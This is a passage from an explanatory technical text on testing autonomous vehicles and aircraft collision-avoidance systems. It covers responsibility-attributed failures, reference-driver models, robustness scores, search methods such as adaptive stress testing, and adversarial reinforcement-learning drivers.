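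| Extra delay in the program | It crashes at gaps below | Width of the useful band | Share of crashes that are useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 seconds | 23.3 m | 12 m | 51% |
| 0.5 seconds | 15.3 m | 4 m | 26% |
| 0.1 seconds | 12.1 m | 0.8 m | 7% |

The last column, which assumes that every gap is equally likely, supports Wachi's claim that useful failures are especially hard to find when other agents are present. A tester who counts only collisions will find many, but fewer of them will reveal a fault in the program as the program improves.

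A third car can make even a 20-meter gap hard to judge. Suppose another driver is following 10 meters behind the tested car at the same speed, reacts after 1.5 seconds and brakes just as hard. The follower would gain 12 meters while both cars slow to 12 m/s, so it would hit the tested car from behind. Prompt braking would then have prevented one collision but led to another, and whether that is the program's failure depends on what drivers can reasonably expect of one another.

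Plausibility needs a separate check. *Generating Useful Accident-Prone Driving Scenarios via a Learned Traffic Prior* (2021) presents STRIVE, a program that searches for collisions using a model of how real traffic moves. Its scenarios were more plausible than those of a similar generator without that model. STRIVE's developers call a scenario useful if it is solvable, meaning that the tested car has some way to avoid the collision. This is a loose standard, since avoiding the collision may take a perfectly timed swerve that no ordinary driver could manage.

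### Comparing the car with a careful driver

Xiao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles*, use a stricter test. They first run the encounter with the system under test and save the intruder's trajectory. Then they replay that trajectory and let a model of a careful and competent driver control the tested car's speed. The collision is attributable to the system if the system crashes and the model does not. With C = 1 for a collision and C = 0 for none, the condition is

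C(system under test) = 1 and C(reference driver) = 0

The choice of reference driver can change which collisions count as preventable. UN Regulation 157, which sets the rules for approving automated lane-keeping systems, offers two driver models for deciding which collisions a careful and competent human could prevent, and the driver in both can only brake.

One uses fixed thresholds. It ignores a neighboring car until that car's center is more than 0.375 meters from the middle of its own lane. It then takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk and 0.75 seconds to start braking, and brakes only if the cars would collide within two seconds at their current speeds.

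The other, called the Fuzzy Safety Model, brakes in proportion to the danger. It has the reaction time and maximum braking of the good driver in the example. In that cut-in, comfortable braking at 4 m/s² would be enough at gaps of 14 meters or more (6 + 8² ÷ (2 × 4) = 14). Between 14 and 11.3 meters, the model brakes harder as the gap shrinks, reaching 5 m/s² at about 12.7 meters and the maximum of 6 at 11.3. At longer gaps, it may still brake gently in case the car cutting in suddenly stops. These figures leave out the time braking takes to build up, about half a second for maximum braking, but the model can start reacting while the other car is still in its own lane.

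In *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval*, Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024) compared both models with real drivers. They took 38 cut-ins in which American drivers had narrowly avoided crashing, removed the drivers' braking and let each model take over. With no braking at all, 24 of the 38 would have ended in a crash.

The threshold model typically braked half a second later than the human driver and crashed three times. All three crashes involved an intruder moving sideways quickly, and the model's delay is the same however fast the intruder moves. With 3.5-meter lanes and a 1.8-meter-wide intruder moving sideways at 1 m/s, the intruder is about 0.7 meters into the tested car's lane when the model starts to brake. At 2 m/s, it is about 1.8 meters in, so the whole intruder has crossed the line.

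The fuzzy model never crashed, but it typically braked 0.7 seconds earlier than the human. In five cases it braked more than two seconds earlier, and once it braked for a car two lanes away. Some of this earlier braking may be right, because the volunteers were ordinary drivers, two thirds of them under 35, and a careful driver should brake earlier than they did. But a model that responds to every small drift may avoid crashes that people could not. *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) adds that a reference driver can be too careful, which would make automated cars too conservative.

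A tester who uses the threshold model may therefore excuse crashes that ordinary drivers avoid, while one who uses the fuzzy model may blame a system for crashes that people can't prevent. Olleja and colleagues showed the first problem directly but could only infer the second, because their 38 events included no crashes by human drivers.

### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues at the driving-technology company Mobileye base their safety model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), on blame. It requires an automated car never to cause an accident and to allow for other drivers' reasonable mistakes. It does not require the car to avoid every accident, because no car can guarantee that. A car surrounded by others on a highway may have nowhere to go when one of them swerves into it.

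RSS expresses five driving rules mathematically. A car must not hit another car from behind or cut in recklessly. It must not insist on its right of way, and it must be careful where visibility is poor. If it can avoid an accident without causing another, it must do so.

For two cars traveling in the same direction, the minimum safe distance is

*d* = *v*ᵣρ + ½*a*ρ² + (*v*ᵣ + ρ*a*)² / (2*b*ᵣ) − *v*𝒻² / (2*b*𝒻)

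Here *v*ᵣ and *v*𝒻 are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's response time. The formula assumes the worst case, in which the rear car accelerates at *a* during its response time and then brakes at only *b*ᵣ, while the front car brakes as hard as *b*𝒻. If the rear car responds in 0.75 seconds, accelerates at 2 m/s² and brakes at 6 m/s², and the front car brakes at 7 m/s², two cars traveling at 20 m/s need about 26 meters between them. In the cut-in example, the safe distance is about 44 meters, much more than 11.3 meters, because it allows for the intruder braking to a complete stop.

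When the gap becomes unsafe, the rear car must brake at *b*ᵣ or harder after its response time, until the gap is safe again. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car that always does this will never hit the car ahead, provided that the car ahead never reverses or brakes harder than *b*𝒻. A driver who doesn't respond properly is responsible for any accident that results. The close follower in the example is therefore responsible, because they should have kept a much longer distance.

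The rules also let a car work out its limits for each neighbor separately and obey the strictest, so three neighbors require three calculations rather than a search through 10²¹ scenarios. But like the earlier proof about the emergency-braking program, the rules cover the car's decisions and not its measurements.

The guarantee also depends on the numbers chosen. If the front car could stop instantly, two cars at 20 m/s would need to stay 54 meters apart, which is impractical in ordinary traffic. If *b*𝒻, the hardest braking assumed for the front car, is too low, the guarantee fails whenever someone brakes harder than that. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set these numbers because they determine what drivers may assume about each other.

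### How many generated collisions are attributable

Xiao and colleagues built a scenario generator called CARS. At each moment it identifies the nearby car most likely to come into conflict with the tested car, and a trained network steers that car toward a collision. They compared CARS with three other generators on nuScenes, a set of recordings of city driving in Boston and Singapore. They used the fuzzy model as their main reference driver, then repeated the analysis with a Japanese model of a careful and competent driver and with RSS.

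| Generator | Collisions | Attributable (fuzzy model) | Attributable (Japanese model) | Attributable (RSS) | Time steps with infeasible motion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STRIVE | about 410 | 7.3% | 5.8% | 6.1% | 36% |
| Bezier-CAT | about 570 | 21.1% | 36.4% | 15.0% | 73% |
| SafeSim | 29 | 44.8% | 44.8% | 44.8% | 13% |
| CARS | 408 | 88.7% | 79.7% | 97.1% | 0.04% |

The last column gives the share of time steps in which the attacking car accelerated, braked or turned more sharply than the set limits. The collision totals for the other three generators follow from their percentages and their numbers of attributable collisions. A developer using STRIVE would have to look through about 14 collisions to find one attributable to the tested system, while with CARS nearly nine out of ten would be. Useful failures may therefore be rare when other road users are present partly because many generators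 search for any collision they can cause.

CARS's own developers made the comparison, and it favors their definition of success. STRIVE counted a scenario as useful if the driver could avoid the collision in any way, including steering, so a braking-only driver will reject some of those scenarios. Bezier-CAT is a rule-based imitation of an earlier system called CAT, so its result is weak evidence about CAT itself. SafeSim's figure is based on 13 attributable collisions out of 29, and the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 28 to 62 percent, but even 62 percent is well below CARS's result.

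The share of collisions that are attributable also depends on how well the tested system drives. The main experiment tested a research planner. CARS did almost as well against two other planners, where 87.8 and 86.0 percent of collisions were attributable, but Xiao and colleagues did not test it on a commercial driving program. A program that makes fewer avoidable mistakes would probably have a smaller share, as in the cut-in example.

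It is also unclear why CARS does so well. Xiao and colleagues call its training objective attribution-aware, but their published reward formula has no term for attribution. The attacking car is rewarded for getting closer to the tested car and for hitting it, and the reference driver is used only afterwards, to classify the collisions. The high share may come mainly from smooth, gradual approaches, which leave a good driver time to brake. With a simpler version of the network, the share fell to 45.2 percent and infeasible motion rose to 27 percent.

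Under the fuzzy model, 76.4 percent of CARS's collisions were attributable on recordings of Chinese highways, compared with 57.5 percent on recordings of a German roundabout. Cars in a roundabout often approach from the side, and the reference driver can only slow down along the tested car's original path. A human might steer around the other car, so some of the remaining 42.5 percent of roundabout collisions may also have been avoidable.

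Xiao and colleagues base a mathematical argument on this limitation. If a driver who only brakes can avoid a collision in the replay, at least one way of avoiding it exists, so the attributable share is a lower bound on the share that some controller could have avoided. It may exceed the share that a careful human could have avoided, because the fuzzy model may brake earlier than a person would. The replay also keeps the intruder on a fixed trajectory, although a real driver might have reacted to the earlier braking.

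CARS also steers only one attacker at a time, so it does not search for failures that need two cars to act together. All its road users are vehicles, and adding pedestrians and cyclists would require separate limits on movement and rules about responsibility. The feasibility check in CARS shows that a car could physically make a movement, but not that drivers often do.

### Learning from unavoidable collisions

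A collision that the reference driver could not avoid may still show that the tested car should have been more cautious beforehand. Suppose the car is passing a line of slower traffic at 20 m/s when a car doing 12 m/s cuts in 10 meters ahead. Even prompt braking would not prevent a collision. If the tested car had slowed to 16 m/s before the cut-in, prompt braking would have avoided the collision with a gap of only 4.3 meters. A tester who discards the collision as unavoidable would miss that the car was passing too fast.

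The severity of a crash can also reveal a fault. At a gap of 8 meters, the good driver still crashes, but braking reduces the closing speed at impact from 8 m/s to about 6.3 m/s. A program that hits the intruder at the full 8 m/s has responded too late, even though the collision is not attributable to the program.

A human standard may also be too lenient for a machine. Under Regulation 157, automated systems are expected to prevent some collisions that a human could not. In this cut-in, a program that reacts in 0.2 seconds needs a gap of about 6.9 meters to avoid a collision, compared with 11.3 for the reference driver. If the program crashes at 9 meters, its developers should investigate, even though the reference driver would also have crashed.

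Developers can keep these cases in a separate list and consider what drawbacks earlier caution would have had. Slowing from 20 to 16 m/s adds 12.5 seconds to each kilometer. That may be worthwhile beside a line of stop-and-go traffic where drivers keep changing lanes, but a car that slowed down beside every slower vehicle would hold up the traffic behind it and might provoke risky overtaking.

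## Searching a simulator for failures

A simulator can run thousands of encounters overnight, but a tester still has to decide which ones. A search program can make those choices using the results of earlier runs. If the only results are "pass" and "fail", the program has almost nothing to guide it before the first failure, because a run where one car cuts in front of another and misses it by half a meter gets the same "pass" as a run where it misses by 50 meters. Testers therefore turn the specification into a score that measures how close each run came to violating it.

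### From a rule to a score

Signal temporal logic is a formal language for rules about quantities that change over time, such as distances and speeds. It joins simple comparisons with "and", "or" and "not", and adds words about time such as "always" and "eventually". Corso and colleagues use it to write the aircraft rule described earlier:

□ ¬(*d*ₕ < 500 ∧ *d*ᵥ < 100)

The symbols □, ¬ and ∧ mean "always", "not" and "and", and *d*ₕ and *d*ᵥ are the horizontal and vertical distances in feet.

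Every rule in this language comes with a robustness, a number that is positive when a trajectory obeys the rule and negative when it breaks it. Each comparison contributes its margin. "And" takes the smaller of two margins, "or" takes the larger, "not" reverses the sign, and "always" takes the smallest value over the whole trajectory. For the aircraft rule, this gives

ρ = min over all *t* of max(*d*ₕ(*t*) − 500, *d*ᵥ(*t*) − 100)

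The larger margin counts at each moment because one kind of separation is enough. Here are two short flights:

| Moment | Flight A: horizontal, vertical (feet) | Larger margin | Flight B: horizontal, vertical (feet) | Larger margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,000, 400 | 2,500 | 3,000, 300 | 2,500 |
| 2 | 1,500, 250 | 1,000 | 1,500, 150 | 1,000 |
| 3 | 400, 180 | 80 | 400, 40 | −60 |
| 4 | 1,200, 300 | 700 | 1,200, 100 | 700 |

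Flight A has a robustness of 80, so it is safe with 80 feet to spare. Flight B has a robustness of −60 and breaks the rule at the third moment.

A continuous score can also reveal a loss of safety that a collision count does not show. *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues, 2026) reports 18,356 simulations of cars crossing an intersection, about half of which fed the cars false information about the traffic. One type of error, which the paper calls linear drift, brought the cars significantly closer to other vehicles without a statistically significant rise in collisions.

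But the score can mislead a search. Suppose two aircraft pass 900 feet apart horizontally and 180 feet apart vertically. Each distance is 80 percent above its limit, yet the robustness score is 400 and comes entirely from the horizontal distance. If the search reduces the vertical distance to 20 feet, the score stays at 400 even though the encounter is much more dangerous. Dividing each distance by its limit puts the two on the same scale, but the score still doesn't change when only the vertical distance shrinks. Corso and colleagues describe smoother versions of the score, and a method that scores each quantity separately and learns which one to optimize.

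### What each kind of search needs

Random sampling needs only a simulator that runs and reports failures. It never gets stuck, but it doesn't use earlier results to choose later tests, so it takes a very long time to find rare failures.

Simulated annealing starts with one encounter and keeps making small random changes to it. It accepts every change that lowers the score, and accepts one that raises the score by Δ with probability e^(−βΔ). If β is 1 per meter, it has a 37 percent chance of accepting a change that adds a meter to the smallest distance between the cars. Accepting some changes that raise the score helps the search leave a local minimum, an encounter that every small change makes safer even though a very different encounter would end in a crash. Evolutionary algorithms work on a population of encounters. They combine the most dangerous ones, change the results at random and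 keep the most dangerous for the next round.

Bayesian optimization fits a statistical model to the scores so far. The model predicts the score of each untried encounter and how uncertain that prediction is. The search then runs the most promising encounter. The extra calculation is worthwhile when each run is slow. In *SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026), each scenario took between tens of seconds and several minutes in detailed driving simulators. The usual statistical model, a Gaussian process, works poorly with many variables or many runs.

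All of these methods can work with a simulator that returns a single score at the end of a run. But they treat the whole encounter as one point in a space with a dimension for every choice. If one car can change its acceleration every tenth of a second for 30 seconds, that space has 300 dimensions. The methods also stall when changing the choices doesn't change the score. For example, the program described earlier loses track of a car once a truck has hidden it for three seconds. Hiding the car for 2.9 seconds produces the same distances as hiding it for one second, so the score doesn't guide the search toward hiding it longer.

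Path planning algorithms build an encounter step by step. One of them, the rapidly exploring random tree, starts with a tree containing only the simulation's initial state. It repeatedly picks a random state as a goal, finds the nearest state in the tree, applies a disturbance that should lead toward the goal, and adds the resulting state to the tree. The algorithm can reuse the first ten seconds of one run in hundreds of others, but the simulator must expose its state and be able to return to an earlier one.

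The method also needs a measure of the distance between states, which is hard to define in traffic. If the goal is a car in a certain place with its turn signal on, it isn't obvious whether a car 5 meters away with its signal on is closer to that goal than one in the right place with its signal off. The tree may also keep growing toward states that no sequence of disturbances can reach. One variant, which works backward from a collision, was better at finding rare failures of an adaptive cruise control system, but it needs a simulator that can start from any state the tester specifies.

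Tree search treats the encounter as a series of moves, as a chess program treats a game. It tries different disturbances at each step and runs more simulations on the branches that have turned out dangerous. One version, Las Vegas tree search, first tries long, extreme disturbances, such as full braking for several seconds, and moves on to shorter and milder ones if those cause no failure. Long encounters are hard for any tree search because the number of branches multiplies at each step.

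### Adaptive stress testing

A search for the lowest score tends to find bizarre encounters, since another driver can nearly always cause a crash by swerving at the last moment. Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely failure instead. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, describe the tester as a player in a decision process. At each time step the player sees the state of the simulation, *s*, and picks a disturbance, *x*. The simulator moves to the next state and the player receives a reward:

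| When | Reward |
|---|---|
| The run ends in a failure | a fixed bonus, *R* |
| The run ends without a failure | −*d*, where *d* is the distance by which it missed |
| Any earlier step | log *p*(*x* given *s*), the logarithm of the disturbance's probability |

The penalty for missing guides the player toward danger before it has found any failure. The use of logarithms steers the search toward likely failures. Adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so among runs that end in failure, the one with the most probable sequence of disturbances has the highest total reward.

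Suppose the car ahead holds its speed in any given second with probability 0.899, brakes moderately with probability 0.1 and brakes hard with probability 0.001. The tested car crashes if the car ahead brakes moderately for two seconds, or if it brakes hard for one second and then holds its speed. With a bonus of 100 for a crash, the player earns 100 + 2 ln 0.1 ≈ 95.4 for the first crash and 100 + ln 0.001 + ln 0.899 ≈ 93.0 for the second. The first earns more because it is about 11 times as likely. If the car ahead holds its speed for both seconds and the tested car misses it by 8 meters, the player gets −8 + 2 ln 0.899 ≈ −8.2.

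The bonus has to be large enough to make a crash score higher than a near miss. Without it, the first crash would score −4.6 and an uneventful run that missed by half a meter would score −0.7, so the player would learn to produce near misses.

This reward ignores how severe a crash is and whether any driver could have avoided it. Once the player has found a failure, it searches for likelier failures rather than different ones. The most likely single path to failure may also matter less than a large group of slightly less likely paths that together happen more often.

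### Near collisions with ACAS X

Lee and colleagues used the method on prototypes of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. American aviation authorities developed it to replace TCAS. The prototype came as a compiled program with its internal state hidden, so the player could not see *s*. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation*, a later description of the same problem, adds that the simulator was too complicated to control every part of it explicitly.

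Lee and colleagues solved both problems by letting the player choose only the seeds for the simulator's random number generator. The same sequence of seeds always produces the same encounter, so the tree search can return to any earlier point by replaying the seeds that led there. The search also limits how many seeds it tries at each point. With their settings, it would try about 25 seeds in the first 100 visits to a point. But similar seeds do not produce similar maneuvers, so the search cannot use success with one seed to choose the next.

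The researchers took 100 two-aircraft encounters from a statistical model of American air traffic and fixed the starting positions. For each encounter, the search ran 2,000 simulations of up to 50 seconds and varied how the pilots flew when they were not following an instruction. The simulated pilots obeyed every instruction, responding after five seconds to the first and after three seconds to later ones. The sensors had no noise. A failure was a near mid-air collision, meaning any violation of the aircraft rule above.

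The search found a failure in 18 of the 100 encounters. In one, the system told a pilot to climb, but the two aircraft crossed in altitude before the pilot reacted. The pilot then began climbing from below the other aircraft, and the system reversed its instruction too late. In other cases, a pilot flew hard in the wrong direction before obeying. Lee and colleagues judged some of these maneuvers even rarer than their model implied, because the real system warns pilots about nearby traffic beforehand and the simulation left out those warnings.

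With three aircraft, 25 of 100 encounters ended in a near collision. Some exposed a weakness in how the aircraft coordinate, which they do by agreeing in pairs on who climbs and who descends. An aircraft that gets conflicting messages normally stays level while the others fly around it. In the encounters that exposed the weakness, all three got conflicting messages, so all received the same instruction and none gained separation. The developers already knew of the problem and were working on it.

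The 18 percent is not ACAS X's failure rate. In a separate set of six million simulated encounters, a later version had a near collision in about one in 5,700, about 20 percent fewer than TCAS. The search may also have missed failures in the other 82 encounters.

Random sampling found no near collisions when given the same computing time and the same 100 starting positions. The fixed starting positions may have put it at a disadvantage. If one in 5,700 random encounters leads to a near collision, 200,000 new ones, as many as the runs in the main two-aircraft experiment, would contain about 35 near collisions. This comparison is rough because the rate comes from a different version of the software.

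The method can also compare two systems. Lee and colleagues ran ACAS X and TCAS side by side with the same seeds and rewarded the search algorithm when ACAS X failed and TCAS did not. They kept the ten highest-scoring runs from each of 2,700 starting positions, and in 28 of these 27,000 runs only ACAS X failed. When they reversed the roles, they found 39 runs in which only TCAS failed. In some of the 28, ACAS X had given its instruction later than TCAS. It tends to do this, which spares pilots unnecessary alerts but leaves less time when an aircraft is climbing fast. A developer could compare the old and new versions of a system in the same way to find out what an update has made worse.

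### Finding the same failure again

Those 28 runs came from only ten starting positions. This kind of repetition is the main weakness of guided search, because once the search finds one dangerous encounter, small variations on it score highest.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Conflicts to Collisions*, measured the effect on Apollo 7.0, driving software from the Chinese company Baidu. AV-Fuzzer, an evolutionary search, scores encounters by how close the cars come to colliding. Over 100 consecutive steps, nearly all the collisions it found were of the same type.

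Their alternative first looks for conflicts, in which two vehicles reach the same place within three seconds of each other. Conflicts are much more common than collisions and occur in many forms. The search then takes the encounter with the most conflicts and adjusts the other cars' speeds to turn one of them into a collision. Each method ran 1,600 simulations on a straight road with two other cars, and repeated this three times:

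| Average per run | Conflicts first | AV-Fuzzer | MOSAT (another evolutionary search) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions found | 310 | 302 | 266 |
| Types of collision | 11 | 5 | 9 |
| Simulations before the first collision | 12 | 13 | 7 |

The conflict search and AV-Fuzzer found almost the same number of collisions, but AV-Fuzzer found fewer than half as many types. When Chen and colleagues removed the conflict stage from their method, it found seven types. But they sorted collisions by how the vehicles moved, so the types don't identify which faults caused the collisions.

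A search can also aim directly for variety. Liang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *From Particles to Perils*, generate random scenes and pick the one most different from every scene they have already run. Their program then moves the road users toward positions where a trained model predicts danger, while pushing them apart so that they do not all end up in the same spot. In tests of Apollo 8.0 on four maps, between 18 and 30 percent of runs produced a violation, compared with 16 to 24 percent for their version of MOSAT. On a rural map, the traffic in those violations had started from 80 percent of the available starting points, compared with 56 percent for MOSAT.

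These figures measure how varied the tests were, not how varied the faults were. Liang and colleagues found more violations in Autoware, an open-source driving program, than in Apollo. They suspect that Autoware sometimes fails to detect stationary or slow vehicles in the simulator they used, a problem others had already reported. Many of the crashes, though they happened in different places, may therefore have had the same cause. Besides crashes, the violations include crossing a solid line and standing still for more than 15 seconds with a clear route ahead.

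Coverage measures show how much of the space of scenarios a set of tests has reached. One of them, dispersion, is the largest distance from any scenario to its nearest test. Suppose a tester of the faulty cut-in program tries gaps of 10, 30 and 50 meters in a range of 5 to 60. The dispersion is 10 meters, because a gap of 20 is 10 meters from the nearest test. The faulty band from 12 to 27 meters is 15 meters wide, so a dispersion below 7.5 would have guaranteed a test inside it. Star discrepancy is the largest difference between a region's share of the tests and its share of the space. If nine tests out of ten fall in one half of the range, the discrepancy is at least 0.4.

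Such guarantees require a very large number of tests when there are many variables, because each variable multiplies the number needed. Coverage of the simulator's states may never get near 100 percent, because some states are unreachable. For that case, Corso and colleagues describe a practical rule of stopping when new tests hardly raise coverage. None of these measures indicates whether the untested regions are dangerous or common in traffic.

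### Splitting a scene into pairs

Dense traffic makes all of these searches harder. Corso, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Scalable Autonomous Vehicle Safety Validation through Dynamic Programming and Scene Decomposition*, tested a simple rule-based driver turning left onto a road with four other cars. They described each car by its position, speed, lane and turn signal, which gave 900 possible states per car. A computer can work through the 810,000 joint states of two cars, but five cars have about 6 × 10¹⁴ joint states.

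They therefore analyzed the tested car with one other car at a time. For each state of a pair, they calculated the probability *v* that it leads to a collision, working backward from the collisions themselves:

*v*(*s*) = Σ *p*(*x* given *s*) × *v*(*s*′)

Here *s*′ is the state that follows disturbance *x*, and *v* is 1 for a collision and 0 for a safe ending. The tester picks each disturbance with probability proportional to its term in the sum. Suppose the other car speeds up with probability 0.01, and half of the encounters in which it does end in a collision. When it doesn't speed up, only one encounter in 1,000 ends in a collision. The two terms are 0.005 and 0.00099, so the tester makes the car speed up 83 percent of the time.

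To handle the full scene, the researchers trained a neural network to weight the four pairs' estimates and add another estimate learned from simulations with all five cars. The resulting tester caused a collision in 22 percent of runs, compared with 0.11 percent for random sampling. Choosing all disturbances equally often caused collisions in 3.3 percent of runs, but used far less likely disturbances. In one collision, a car signaled a turn but drove straight on, and the tested car pulled out in front of it.

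The drawback appears when a failure needs three parties. In the earlier example, a car cuts in front of the tested car while another driver follows too closely. The tested car brakes to avoid the intruder, and the follower hits it from behind. This collision needs both other cars, because the tested car has no reason to brake without the intruder and nothing hits it without the follower. Each pair therefore looks safe, and only the part of the network trained on the full scene can learn otherwise, once it has come across such a collision. Similarly, the three-way confusion in ACAS X could not have happened with only two aircraft.

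Corso, Lee and Kochenderfer also let only one car deviate from normal driving in each 0.18-second step. This reduces the choices per step from 2,401 to 28. Two cars can still act almost simultaneously by taking turns, but they cannot both brake hard for two seconds. Failures can depend on several road users acting in sequence. In a case Liang and colleagues found by searching on Apollo, a vehicle accelerated behind a cyclist, the cyclist moved over to let it pass, and Apollo hit the cyclist.

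Testers can also split the system under test. In a method from Corso and colleagues' survey, the tester first replaces the car's learned perception with a perfect version and then with a very bad one. In the cut-in, a prompt program crashes at gaps below 12 meters even with perfect perception. Above 12 meters, it crashes only if it fails to detect the other car in time. The tester then needs to search for misleading images only at gaps above 12 meters.

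### Fast simulators and detailed ones

A fast simulator often leaves out the cameras and laser sensors and gives the driving program the exact position of every object. Sorokin and colleagues found that the same scenario can fail in a fast simulator but not in a detailed one, or the reverse. A search that uses only the fast simulator can therefore waste time on false failures and miss real ones.

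SimFusion first runs a sample of scenarios in both a fast simulator and a detailed one and learns to predict where they agree. During the search, it uses the fast simulator where it predicts agreement and the detailed one everywhere else. It was tested on Autoware Mini, a complete driving program, and FrenetiX, a motion planner, both of which also run on research vehicles. The scenarios were a pedestrian crossing, a cut-in and a highway lane change. On average, SimFusion found 2.1 times as many failures confirmed by the detailed simulator as a search using only that simulator, with 31 percent fewer detailed runs. Choosing between the simulators at random did not produce the same gain. SimFusion cannot predict whether the detailed simulator's results match what would happen on the road.

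Some failures appear only when the simulator produces images. *Drivora* (2026), which presents a shared platform for search-based testing, includes a driving program built on a vision-language model, a network that interprets images and text together. The program misidentified a speed-limit sign as a stop sign and kept the car stationary. The platform can also run the same software in several cars at once, and in one demonstration the cars deadlocked. Even the best search would miss that failure if the test had only one automated car among simulated human drivers.

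## Training adversarial drivers to make the software fail

A search program looks for a sequence of events that makes the tested car crash from a given starting position, and must repeat the search for each new position. A tester can instead train an adversarial agent to drive another car. The agent learns over thousands of simulated encounters how to make the tested car's software fail. After training, it reacts to whatever the tested car does, so the tester can also use it in new situations.

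Most adversarial agents use reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and gradually favors those that earn more reward. Multi-agent reinforcement learning trains several programs at once, which is harder because each has to adapt to the others while their behavior keeps changing.

Wachi's FailMaker-AdvRL (2019) was an early system of this kind for driving. Newer systems, which learn from recorded traffic and test more capable driving programs, have superseded it. But their designers still face the four obstacles that Wachi described.

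### Four obstacles and four answers

The simplest reward gives every adversary a point when the tested car fails. The adversaries then learn to ram it, which produces only trivial crashes. Wachi therefore gives each adversary a goal of its own, such as staying in the center of the road and arriving quickly. At each moment it earns

*r* = *r̂* + α*r̄*

where *r̂* is the personal reward for pursuing that goal, *r̄* is the adversarial reward for making the tested car fail, and α sets the balance between them. Suppose a clean drive earns 10 points, a crash forfeits them all, and the adversarial rewards for one failure add up to α. With α = 5, ramming earns 5 points, so driving normally pays better. With α = 20, ramming earns 20. Making the tested car crash while staying unharmed always earns the most, but it is harder to learn, so an adversary with a large α may settle for ramming.

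When several adversaries surround the tested car, it is often unclear which of them caused the failure. Rewarding them all would encourage some to repeat actions that had no effect. FailMaker-AdvRL therefore reruns the encounter with the same random seed and one adversary at a time. Any adversary that makes the tested car fail by itself counts as a contributor. The program then tests the remaining adversaries in pairs, then in larger groups up to a chosen size. If it stops at pairs, a failure involving ten adversaries needs at most 55 reruns (10 single and 45 pairs), while testing every possible group would take up to 1,023.

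Wachi argues that small groups are enough because most accidents involve few cars. If groups are limited to two adversaries, a failure that requires three has no identified contributor, so none of them earns a reward for it. Removing cars can also change the encounter, because the tested car and the remaining adversaries then react to different traffic.

A third obstacle is that the adversaries learn only at the end of an encounter whether the tested car failed, which gives them little idea of which actions mattered. Wachi spreads the reward over the encounter according to closeness:

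*g* = exp(−β × distance)

The share of an adversary's reward assigned to each moment is its *g* at that moment divided by the sum of its *g* over the encounter. If β is 0.1 per meter and the adversary is 30, 20 and then 10 meters away, it receives 9, 24 and 67 percent of the reward at those moments. With several contributors, the formula scales each one's reward by its closeness. Closeness is a crude guide to cause. If a car brakes hard far ahead and sets off a chain of braking, a car closer to the crash may get most of the reward. Wachi suggests using time to collision instead.

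The adversaries may have few failures to learn from. Programs of this kind store past encounters in a memory and train on random samples from it. If the tested car fails in 3 percent of encounters, about 97 percent of the samples show it driving safely. FailMaker-AdvRL keeps successes and failures in separate memories and draws a set share from each. In one experiment, half of each training batch came from failures for the first 2,500 encounters, and three quarters after that. The tested car still has to fail occasionally at the start, or the failure memory will be empty.

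### What Wachi's experiments showed

The first experiment used a simple flat world in which the tested program had to move toward a goal and keep its distance from others. It failed in 2.4 percent of 1,000 episodes with one harmless companion, 95.6 percent with one trained adversary, and 99.2 percent with three adversaries.

The second took place in AirSim, Microsoft's driving simulator, on a two-lane, one-way coastal road. The tested program followed a path that a person had driven earlier and kept its distance from the nearest car. An accident counted as a failure, and so did arriving very late. Wachi removed parts of the method to see what each contributed. These are the results with one other car:

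| What the other car learned from | Tested car failed | Other car failed |
|---|---|---|
| Personal reward only (ordinary traffic) | 3.4% | 2.9% |
| Adversarial reward only (pure attacker) | 98.0% | 98.0% |
| Both rewards | 5.4% | 1.9% |
| Both, shared out by closeness | 42.3% | 1.8% |
| The same, with contributor identification | 65.6% | 2.0% |
| The same, with separate memories (full method) | 78.1% | 2.8% |

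The pure attacker almost always wrecked itself too. The full method's adversary failed about as rarely as an ordinary car while making the tested car fail in 78.1 percent of episodes. In one such episode, it made the tested car hit a rock without touching anything itself.

Dividing the reward by closeness raised the failure rate the most, by about 37 percentage points. Separate memories added 12.5 points on top of the other two improvements, but without them raised the rate only from 5.4 to 8.1 percent. Stored failures seem to help an adversary little when it can't identify which of its actions led to them.

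The 23-point gain from contributor identification is puzzling, because with a single adversary there is nobody to exclude. Rerunning the encounter with only that adversary should repeat it. Wachi doesn't explain the gain. It may be due to differences between training runs, since the paper gives one figure per method and no measure of how much it varies.

Wachi's experiment shows that an adversary can learn to cause failures without crashing itself. It is weak evidence about rare failures, because the tested car failed about once in 29 episodes of ordinary traffic, so random testing would soon have found many cases. The tested car used a simple rule-following controller, and every car had the same path to follow and exact information about the state of the traffic. Trained adversaries would be most useful for software that almost never fails in ordinary driving, but Wachi did not test such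 software.

The percentages also don't measure how useful the failures were. All 781 failures in 1,000 episodes could have come from one fault, and some may have been late arrivals. Wachi treats an adversary's own low failure rate as a sign that its behavior is natural, but a driver who forces other cars off the road and escapes unharmed would also have a low failure rate. Wachi did not check whether a competent driver would have avoided the failures, or repair the controller to see whether it became safer.

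The experiments also do not support the claims in Wachi's abstract about complexity and other road users. The driving program was equally simple in every experiment, and adding a second trained adversary raised the failure rate slightly, to 84.5 percent.

### Plausible attacks and avoidable crashes

Some later systems changed the adversary's reward. In *Training Adversarial yet Safe Agent to Characterize Safety Performance*, Zhu, Sidhu and Redmill (2024) rewarded near misses and penalized collisions. Their adversary drove ahead of the tested car and received the highest reward when the gap between them was a quarter of a meter. They trained adversaries against two versions of a standard car-following program, one with a minimum spacing of 10 meters and one with 20. Adversaries trained against the more cautious 20-meter version learned to brake harder, because they could do so without causing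 a crash. A tester could therefore compare two programs even if neither crashes, by measuring how aggressively an adversary can drive against each one safely. So far this has worked on two versions of one simple program, where everyone knew beforehand which was safer.

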